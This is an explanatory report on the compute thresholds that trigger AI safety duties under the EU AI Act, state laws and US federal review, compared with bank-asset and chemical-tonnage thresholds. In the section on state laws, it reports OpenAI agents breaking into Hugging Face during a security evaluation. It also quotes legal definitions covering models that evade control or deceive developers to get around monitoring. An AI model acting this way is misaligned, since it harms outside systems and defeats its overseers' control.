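# Thresholds that trigger mandatory safety testing of AI models

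## What is a testing threshold, and which ones apply to AI models now?

A testing threshold is the part of a law that determines which AI models must undergo safety testing. Developers release thousands of new models, most of them small or lightly altered copies of older ones, and specialists can need weeks to search a single model thoroughly for dangerous abilities. Lawmakers want to reserve that work for the dangerous models, but nobody knows for certain which those are until someone has tested them. The law therefore has to sort models by something a developer can measure before testing, and most AI laws use the amount of computation that goes into training. The two most discussed thresholds are 10^25 operations, used in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26, used in three American state laws and in South Korea.

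### The parts of a threshold

A threshold is a stated value of a measured quantity above which a legal duty applies. Behind that short definition are five separate choices. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known by its bill number, SB 53, shows each of them:

- What the law measures. Here it is the number of operations used in training. Other rules measure test scores or a company's revenue.
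- Where the line is. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier model".
- What or whom the rule covers. The count belongs to the model, but the duties fall on the company that trained it, the "frontier developer". If that company and its affiliates took in more than $500 million the year before, it is a "large frontier developer" and owes more.
- What follows from crossing the line. In California, the developer has to publish certain documents and report certain incidents.
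- Who may change it. Only the Legislature can, though a state department has to send it recommendations every year.

The obligations a threshold triggers matter at least as much as its level, although public debate is mostly about the level. A low threshold that requires a company to publish a web page is less of a burden than a high one that requires it to spend months on tests.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point, such as 3.1 × 2.4. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation, FLOPS, for the number of these operations per second. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations a second, would perform 10^25 FLOP in under twelve days and 10^26 in a little under four months. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, including any later training the law requires developers to count.

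Training compute is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the risk the law is meant to control. Minimum driving age is another proxy. A clerk can check age on a birth certificate but can't check judgement behind the wheel, so the rule excludes some fifteen-year-olds who would drive safely and lets through some forty-year-olds who don't.

Proxies for risk can miss dangerous models and needlessly cover others. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, largely on virus genomes, could fall below the threshold even if it can help someone design a dangerous pathogen. A chatbot trained wastefully with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would cross the European threshold even if it were no more capable than models anyone can already download. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so lawmakers need a better proxy to reduce both. The California Legislature acknowledged part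 of this problem in its findings for SB 53, where it accepted that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

The last term is notch, a threshold at which costs jump all at once. Suppose training a model with 10^25 FLOP or more triggers tests that cost $5 million. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP pays nothing, while one that continues to 1.01 × 10^25 pays $5 million, even though nobody could tell the two models apart.

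### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations to American policy. Developers had to tell the Department of Commerce about training runs above it and share the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a model or try to elicit harmful behaviour. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 at the time, so the general requirement would first apply to the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

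European negotiators settled on 10^25 in the final talks on the AI Act in December 2023. The European Commission said this threshold covered the strongest models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. The American figure is ten times higher, at least partly because the American order was meant to give early warning of future models, while the Europeans wanted to impose duties on models that already existed.

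California then tried to require testing above the higher threshold. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess whether these models could cause mass harm before releasing them, keep a means of shutting them down and pay for yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. One of his objections was that the threshold relied on size and cost, which he considered a poor guide to danger, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the testing and audit requirements.

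New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at first required a model to pass both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, but the final version adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and signed the amendments in March 2026.

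### The rules as of December 2026

Six sets of rules matter now, and five of them are laws. The table's entries for the American states follow the text of SB 53, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), and a chart of all three state laws in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rule | Line | Main duties above the line | Does it compel testing or an audit? | Status |
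|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Yes, testing | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Publish a transparency report, report incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | No | In force since January 2026 |
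| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents and registration for large developers | No | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Yes, an audit of the company's compliance | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 FLOP, plus conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is | Identify, assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, send results to the science ministry | Risk assessment, with no fixed test | In force since January 2026; no fines for at least the first year |
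| US federal review | A classified cyber benchmark | Up to 30 days of government access before release | No, voluntary | Framework finished August 2026, unpublished |

The EU Act is the clearest case of mandatory safety testing, if that means somebody must examine the model itself for dangerous behaviour. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider may run the tests itself. A model that crosses 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, though the provider can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a new Act. Fines reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

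A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP must be tested if its developer offers it in the EU, but it does not trigger the state laws in California, New York or Illinois.

On paper, South Korea's rule is the next strictest. The Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which the government can revise without going back to the National Assembly. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds further conditions, so compute alone does not bring a system under the rule. Operators of covered systems must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life. This seems hard to do for an advanced system without testing it, but the Act does not prescribe a particular test.

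### What the American state laws require

The three state laws define their main terms in almost the same words, and Latham & Watkins conclude that a developer covered by one will almost certainly be covered by the others if it does business in those states. The central term in all three is "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

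Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold has few obligations. When it releases a model, it must publish a report giving its website, contact details, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, the intended uses and any restrictions on use, but the report doesn't have to cover the model's dangers. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers.

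Large developers have more obligations. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about them, and how it uses outside assessors. With every new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months.

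California and New York compel testing only indirectly, by requiring disclosure and making a company's own promises enforceable. A company breaks the law if its framework promises to test whether a model can help with bioweapons and it then skips the test. A company whose framework promises little testing can probably comply without doing much. Latham & Watkins similarly reads the clause on outside assessors as a commitment that the company words for itself.

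The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a case for stopping there, arguing that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing test procedures into a statute, but a weaker one against the European approach, which requires providers to evaluate their models and leaves the choice of method to guidance that officials can revise.

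Even a model far above 10^26 can do something alarming that nobody has to report, because the reporting duties have a high threshold of their own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a news report of 9 September, noted that the state laws do not capture the incident. The definitions in SB 53 suggest why. Loss of control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside tests designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

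Illinois is the exception among the states because its law requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on its findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require an on-site review and forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

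The auditor examines the company's internal controls and its compliance with the section on frameworks, reports and disclosures. That section does not require the auditor to run the model, so a company with a dangerous model could pass if it had followed its own framework and described the results honestly. The audit still provides a routine outside check that the company has kept its promises, which the Californian scheme lacks. Latham & Watkins expect the pool of auditors to be small at first, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that the Act demands.

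### The voluntary federal review

The federal government has no compute threshold. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, relies on a capability threshold, which is defined by what a model can do in a dangerous field, in this case cyberattack and cyberdefence. The order told several agencies to build a classified benchmarking process and to determine the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence.

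The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports a White House official's statement that they met the deadline. Officials showed the framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day, reports that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the risks. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, however capable they are. By design, it therefore misses an open model with the same hacking skills as a covered closed one.

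This gives a company almost no way to tell whether it is covered. One person familiar with the framework told Axios in September that the definition came down to the government telling industry "you know what I mean". The largest laboratories can manage with that because they talk to the White House anyway. Smaller ones were not part of the discussions, and Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry, like the public, still did not know what the thresholds were. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still described the framework as unpublished and its coverage as unclear.

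Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and there is some reason to doubt that participation is voluntary. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes two interventions from June, before the framework existed. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced the company to withdraw its two strongest models, and OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few partners whom officials approved one at a time. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in the same article that a company has no room to refuse once the White House regards its model as a security risk. The export directive rested on a different legal power, so it does not make the review mandatory, but it does show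 what a company might reasonably fear if it declined.

A separate federal accord has no threshold. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, signed it with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the findings, and that Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the dates the White House added in early December. Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. This schedule is a year ahead of the Illinois audits, though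 the accord covers only the companies that signed it. Microsoft attended the August meeting on the framework but did not sign.

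## What do financial rules show about thresholds based on size?

Financial regulators have used numerical thresholds for more than fifty years. In that time, economists have measured how firms respond, and governments have corrected some of their mistakes. Like AI lawmakers, these regulators rely on proxies, such as using a bank's total assets to estimate the damage its failure would do. Five rules provide the most useful evidence, and they differ in what they measure and how their thresholds change.

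| Rule | What it measures | Line | How the line moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| US standards for large banks | Total assets, averaged over four quarters | $100 billion, with further steps at $250 billion and $700 billion | Only when Congress or the Federal Reserve acts |
| Extra capital for globally important banks | A score built from about a dozen indicators | 130 points | By itself, because the score is a share of a worldwide total |
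| Outside audit of a company's internal controls | Market value of the shares that outsiders hold | $75 million | Only when Congress or the regulator acts |
| US merger notification | Value of the deal | $50 million in 2001 | Every year, with national income |
| US cash reports | Cash a customer moves in a day | $10,000 | It has not moved since 1972 |

### Bank assets and Silicon Valley Bank

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act (2010), which subjected every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets to stricter standards from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The standards included stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession, and a requirement to hold a minimum amount of assets that the bank could sell quickly. Regional banks complained that the threshold grouped them with JPMorgan Chase, which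 was about forty times the size of the smallest of them. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve choose which standards to keep for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve responded in 2019 with four categories, described in National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. Category I holds the eight American banks of global importance. Category II starts at $700 billion in assets, Category III at $250 billion and Category IV at $100 billion. The rules also use measures other than total assets to catch banks that are riskier than their size suggests. A bank with just over $100 billion in assets goes into Category II if it has more than $75 billion in cross-border activity, and into Category III if it has more than $75 billion in, for example, short-term borrowing from financial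 markets.

It did not catch Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which lent to technology start-ups, had about $209 billion in assets and was in Category IV. SVB had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct that April. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's statement that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but "would likely have bolstered the resilience" of the bank. Two of the duties that SVB escaped show why the reviewers were uncertain.

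One was the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares the assets a bank can sell quickly with the cash it could expect to lose in 30 days of stress. A bank needs 100 per cent to pass. The 2019 rule exempted Category IV banks unless they relied heavily on short-term market funding, and SVB relied on deposits. The Federal Reserve later calculated that SVB would have passed the reduced version of the test, with a ratio of about 102 per cent in every month from March 2022 to February 2023. Its reviewers estimated that SVB would have fallen short on the full version, which it would have faced under the older rules, by about 9 per cent in December 2022 and 17 per cent in February 2023. They cautioned that SVB might have managed its cash differently if the ratio had applied to it, partly because it would have had to publish the result every quarter.

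The other was the stress test, which had a threshold of $100 billion in average assets over four quarters. SVB had grown from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, but banks in its category took the test only every other year. SVB therefore never took one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out. A test in 2022 might not have helped, because that year's severe scenario assumed falling interest rates and SVB's losses came from rising rates.

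The Federal Reserve's inspector general blamed supervisors more than the asset threshold. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general did not hold the 2018 and 2019 changes responsible for weak supervision, except during the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's own account supports this reading. As SVB approached $100 billion, supervisors sent it a letter in which they again rated the directors' oversight satisfactory. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* lists concerns from the same letter that could have justified considering a lower rating for management.

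The evidence doesn't show that SVB failed simply because Congress raised the size threshold. SVB was above the Federal Reserve's $100 billion threshold when it collapsed, but the duties at that level were light, some took effect late, and supervisors did not act on what they saw. Raising the threshold does seem to have delayed supervisors during the years when SVB was growing fastest.

### Scores for globally important banks

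The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and regulators agree on international standards, uses a more elaborate measure for the largest banks. It scores each bank in five equally weighted categories: size, links with other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border activity. For each indicator in these categories, the committee divides the bank's amount by the total for all banks in the sample. The score is the weighted average of these shares multiplied by 10,000, so a bank with 2 per cent of the total for every indicator scores 200.

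A bank that scores 130 points or more is a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, and must fund itself with extra capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The bands are 100 points wide. The lowest requires extra capital worth 1 per cent of the bank's risk-weighted assets, the next 1.5 per cent, and so on. The bands replace one big increase in required capital with several smaller ones, but these are still large. A bank with €500 billion in risk-weighted assets that cuts its score from 232 to 228 drops a band and needs €2.5 billion less capital.

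Most of the indicators come from the balance sheet on the last day of the year, so banks can lower their scores by shrinking temporarily around that date, a practice economists call window dressing. In *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik estimated the scores of European Union banks quarterly instead of annually. They found that G-SIBs shrink at year-end by enough to reduce the extra capital they must hold or avoid the designation, mainly by cutting lending to and borrowing from other financial firms.

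Banks have other reasons to shrink in December, so the pattern alone does not prove that the rule causes it. But *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn et al., 2022) found that the year-end reductions were larger at banks that had more to gain from a lower score, and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. A seasonal lull would not cause larger reductions at the banks with more to gain. The study also warns that when banks withdraw services for a few weeks each winter, they can disrupt the markets that depend on those services.

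The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) called window dressing "unacceptable" and proposed to address it by having banks report averages over the year instead of year-end values. The Committee considered basing the average on daily, month-end or quarter-end figures. Daily figures are the hardest to manipulate but the most expensive to compile, while with quarter-end figures banks would need to adjust their balance sheets on only four dates a year. Three trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the proposal did not rest on robust evidence of window dressing.

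Because the score is a share of a total, a bank that shrinks its balance sheet raises the scores of banks that don't. The advantage of using shares is that if every bank grows by 10 per cent, no bank's score changes and the threshold doesn't need updating. American regulators run a second calculation alongside the Basel one, with fixed coefficients instead of shares. Under this calculation, scores rose as the economy grew, even for banks whose relative importance stayed the same. This is threshold drift, in which an unchanged threshold starts to cover different cases. Forvis Mazars' *An Overview of the Modernization of the US Regulatory Capital Framework* reports that the two calculations have increasingly diverged as a result.

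In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the coefficients once and then adjusting them every year for growth in nominal GDP (national output at current prices). It would also average some indicators over time and narrow the bands, so that a small change in score has a smaller effect on required capital.

The one-time adjustment is worth more to the banks than anything else in the package. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, from the Financial Services Forum, the lobby group for the largest American banks, puts the average extra requirement at 2.7 per cent now and 2.3 per cent under the proposal. It would be 1.7 per cent if the Federal Reserve adjusted for all economic growth since 2012, as the group wants. The choice of starting year determines who benefits from indexing. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that Michelle Bowman,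 the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified on 1 December 2026 that she expected to finalise the framework shortly.

### The audit line at $75 million

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting fraud at Enron, required listed companies and their outside auditors to test the internal controls that keep accounts accurate. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the outside audit of their controls, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016). The post also notes that much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it burdens small firms most.

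RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* shows that, among companies that filed reports on their controls for 2004, median audit fees were 1.14 per cent of revenue for those worth up to $75 million and 0.13 per cent for those worth more than $1 billion. This gave companies just below the size threshold a good reason to stay there.

*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) found that some firms stayed small to keep their exemption. They invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares in outsiders' hands. They also released more bad news, which tends to hold down a share price. These steps changed the number that the SEC measured but did not make the firms' accounts more reliable, and what the audit was supposed to protect stayed the same or even got worse.

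Borrowing is a less noticeable way to stay under the $75 million threshold. Public float counts shares but not debt, so a company can use a loan to grow without getting any closer to the limit. When a threshold relies on a single measure, companies can avoid it by growing in ways that the measure doesn't count.

Thresholds of this kind also help researchers, because firms just above and just below the line should otherwise be alike. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the $75 million line to isolate the rule's effect. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, which was part of the rule's purpose, but the costs were high enough to reduce the market value of small firms on balance. This suggests that the firms avoiding the audit were responding to a real expense, but it does not settle whether the line belongs at $75 million, because honest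 accounts also benefit people other than shareholders.

In 2020 the SEC extended the exemption to companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue and a float below $700 million. The change freed some firms with high share prices and few sales, such as young biotechnology companies, from an audit that was expensive relative to their income.

### Mergers that nobody has to report

Since 1976, American companies planning a merger above a certain size have had to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for up to 30 days. The threshold determines only whether they must report. A merger below it can still be illegal, and the agencies can challenge it if they learn of it.

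In February 2001 Congress raised the merger-notification threshold from $15 million to $50 million. The FTC and Justice Department (2002) reported 2,376 notifications in fiscal 2001, about 52 per cent fewer than the year before, and attributed the fall largely to the new thresholds. The same amendment tied the threshold to national income, with yearly adjustments from 2005. These small, predictable increases had brought it to $126.4 million by 2025.

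*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compares deals that the 2001 change newly exempted with deals it didn't affect, before and after the change, to account for general booms or slumps in mergers. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Effectively all of the rise came from companies responding to the lighter scrutiny.

Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) stresses that Wollmann could not show that the additional mergers reduced competition or raised prices. Some of them may have been harmless deals that companies had put off because notification is a nuisance. Still, the increase was among competitors, which have the most reason to fear an investigation. A later study, *Stealth Mergers* (2024), similarly treats the result as apparent confirmation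 that notification deters anticompetitive deals.

The agencies kept their legal authority over small mergers in 2001, but they stopped examining them because no one was notifying them of these deals. Regulators who can act below a threshold need a way to learn about the cases that fall below it.

### The $10,000 cash report and the crime of splitting

American banks must report to the Treasury any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The Treasury set the figure in 1972 and has never changed it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, calculated that the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014, according to GAO (2024).

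Banks filed roughly 167 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000 in the ten fiscal years to 2023. The yearly number has grown by about 62 per cent since 2002, and GAO found that law enforcement used only a small portion of them. In 1972, $10,000 could buy three new cars, but it now buys only part of one, so a rule meant to catch unusual sums has gradually come to catch ordinary business.

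The reporting threshold is also easy to avoid in principle, because anyone can split a deposit of $15,000 into two of $7,500. The government has two defences. The first is an aggregation rule, which counts related amounts together against the threshold. A bank must combine a customer's deposits over the day when it knows they belong together. The second is the offence of "structuring", which Congress created in 1986. Anyone who splits up cash transactions to avoid the report can go to prison for up to five years, even if the money is legal.

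The offence of structuring, or deliberately keeping deposits below the threshold to avoid a report, protects the threshold but has caused problems of its own. The Internal Revenue Service seized the accounts of some shopkeepers and restaurant owners who regularly deposited less than $10,000, without accusing them of any other crime. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to money from an illegal source or money structured to hide another crime. Bank staff still watch for deposits just below the threshold. Anthony (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, told Congress that such deposits are a common reason for banks to file suspicious activity reports. A customer who deposits $9,500 in cash may therefore still be reported, but in a different kind of report from the one used for a $10,500 deposit.

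Politicians now broadly agree that the reporting threshold is too low. A Senate bill would raise it to $30,000 and require the Treasury to adjust it for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*, 2025). In July 2026 lawmakers from both parties pressed the Treasury's financial crimes office to act, and officials said they might (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). This has taken more than fifty years, which suggests there is little reason to rely on a legislature to revisit a number when the only problem is that it becomes more burdensome each year.

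### Designating firms one at a time

Bank thresholds don't cover non-bank companies that can threaten the financial system, as the insurer AIG did in 2008. In response, the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators led by the Treasury secretary. With a two-thirds vote, the council can designate a particular non-bank company for supervision by the Federal Reserve.

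The Council used this power on four companies in 2013 and 2014: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge overturned its designation, partly because the Council had not considered what the designation would cost the company. GE Capital sold most of its lending businesses, and the Council released it, also in 2016. The Council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential, the last of the four, in 2018.

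GE Capital's case is a modest success, since the company became less dangerous and then left the list. The overall record gives less reason to expect designation to make up for a badly placed threshold. Each decision took a long investigation and risked a lawsuit, and a new administration could empty the list. The European Commission's power to designate AI models below 10^25 FLOP has a similar purpose and may face similar difficulties.

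### Raising the bank lines in 2025 and 2026

American bank regulators have recently started to treat inflation-driven drift in thresholds as a fault in itself. In November 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) raised a set of its thresholds and indexed them to inflation. It explained that inflation should not change which banks a rule covers when their real size and risk have stayed the same. The FDIC will generally adjust the thresholds every two years, and only upward, according to Crowe's *FDIC Final Rule Adjusts and Indexes Regulatory Thresholds*.

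Bowman went further in January 2026, when she suggested tying the Federal Reserve's asset thresholds to nominal GDP. A threshold tied to prices stays constant in real terms, whereas one tied to GDP stays constant as a share of the economy and rises faster. *Risk.net* calculated that her proposal would raise the thresholds by 42% and move five banks out of Category III (*Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*). Consumer prices rose by less than a third over the same years.

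The Federal Reserve has since begun to prepare a plan along these lines. According to *美联储，酝酿大动作* (证券时报, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a Reuters report, the plan would raise the top threshold from $700 billion to close to $1 trillion, and the lower threshold for some requirements from $100 billion to close to $150 billion. A bank of SVB's size would still be above the lower threshold. Congress would have to change several other thresholds, and *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026) reported in September on a Senate bill to index bank thresholds.

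Banks have a financial reason to want higher thresholds. They told Reuters that crossing $100 billion in assets can cost tens of millions of dollars a year in staff, systems and reporting. Some banks appear to adjust their business to stay below a threshold. A J.P. Morgan analyst quoted by Banking Dive believed that US Bancorp had been selling assets to delay reaching $700 billion. Reuters also suggests that mid-sized banks have held back from mergers for fear of crossing a threshold. Higher thresholds would remove that obstacle, but critics expect the result to be bigger banks, less competition and more risk to the financial system.

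### How far the lessons carry over to AI

When a law measures size can matter as much as the threshold it sets. Averaging a bank's size over a year makes the figure hard to manipulate but slow to reflect growth, as happened with SVB. Training compute avoids most of this trade-off because it only accumulates. A developer can't temporarily lower a model's total before a reporting date, so the EU can require notification within two weeks of the model reaching 10^25 FLOP or the developer learning that it will.

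The revenue test in the American state laws is closer to the bank rules. Because it uses the previous year's revenue, a company growing as quickly as Silicon Valley Bank did could release a frontier model before it had to meet the duties of a large developer.

The merger evidence supports having two thresholds, a low one that triggers a cheap notification and a higher one that triggers expensive tests. A regulator with the power to designate smaller models can't make much use of it if nobody has to report that those models exist.

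The case for indexing applies less well to AI models. A bank with $100 billion in assets matters less in a larger economy because its failure would damage a smaller share of that economy, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer because newer models are more capable. Raising a compute threshold to keep pace with the industry makes sense if the aim is to supervise the leading developers. It makes much less sense if the aim is to test every model above a fixed level of danger, unless defences have improved.

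Bank assets are also a much more stable measure than training compute. Accountants have agreed on how to count them and outside auditors check the result, whereas developers count their own operations. Most banks change size slowly, which is why SVB's growth was remarkable, and inflation erodes a dollar threshold by only a few per cent a year. Leading AI developers have increased their training compute several-fold in a single year. Avoidance of a compute threshold will also be harder to detect. Economists could detect avoidance at $75 million because thousands of listed companies were spread on either side of that threshold. Only a small number of developers train models near 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, so a cluster just below either figure could be impossible to distinguish from chance.

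## What do chemical rules show about thresholds based on quantity and hazard?

Chemical law is a closer precedent for AI than bank regulation is, because its thresholds decide how much testing a product needs. Tests could show whether a new solvent causes cancer, but they are too slow and expensive to run on every substance, so the law has to limit when they are required.

Chemical regulators distinguish between hazard, which is the harm a substance can do, and exposure, which is how much of it reaches people or the environment. A lethal poison in a sealed flask is highly hazardous but creates almost no exposure. Quantity is a proxy for exposure, since a chemical reaches more people when more of it is sold.

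### How REACH sets the amount of testing

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, took effect in June 2007. The older law had required tests on new substances from as little as 10 kilograms a year but had exempted about 100,000 substances already on the market in 1981. This gave companies a good reason to keep using old, untested chemicals. REACH put old and new substances under the same scheme, with exceptions such as medicines, food and most plastics.

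A company has to register a substance only if it makes or imports at least one tonne of it a year. It must then send a dossier to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and it may not sell the substance in the EU until it has registered. The dossier must contain all the information the company already has about the substance, plus a standard set of results, with more required at higher tonnages.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Annex | Main tests the band adds |
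|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | VII | Physical properties, skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, a single-dose toxicity test, harm to water fleas and algae |
| 10 to 100 | VIII | Genetic damage in mammalian cells, a 28-day repeated-dose study, a first screen for effects on reproduction, short-term harm to fish |
| 100 to 1,000 | IX | A 90-day repeated-dose study, effects on unborn offspring in one species, long-term harm to aquatic life, build-up in fish |
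| 1,000 or more | X | Effects on unborn offspring in a second species, a full study of fertility and offspring, in some cases a cancer study |

The requirements are cumulative, so a company making 2,000 tonnes must submit the results in all four rows. A company making 10 tonnes or more must also write a chemical safety assessment, which sets out how people could come into contact with the substance and how to control the risk. ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017) describes new studies as a last resort. A company can leave out a standard test if it justifies the omission, for example with good data on a very similar substance.

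Companies run the tests in the two lower bands on their own initiative. For the tests in Annexes IX and X, many of which use large numbers of animals, companies must first send ECHA a proposal. They can begin testing only after ECHA issues a decision, according to *The Registration Process*, a guide from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority.

Four bands create smaller jumps in testing requirements than a single threshold would. A company that grows from 9 tonnes to 11 must provide a 28-day study, but not the 90-day study required at 100 tonnes. A company at 99 tonnes still has some reason to stay below 100.

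REACH also based registration deadlines on hazard. Companies had until November 2010 to register existing substances they made or imported in quantities above 1,000 tonnes. The same deadline applied from 100 tonnes for substances very toxic to aquatic life, and from one tonne for those known to cause cancer, mutations or harm to reproduction. The remaining substances had deadlines in 2013 and 2018. Under Article 12, in REACH Online's *Information to be submitted depending on tonnage*, an existing substance in the lowest band, 1 to 10 tonnes, needs the full set of Annex VII information only if it meets criteria for substances that look dangerous or have widespread uses.

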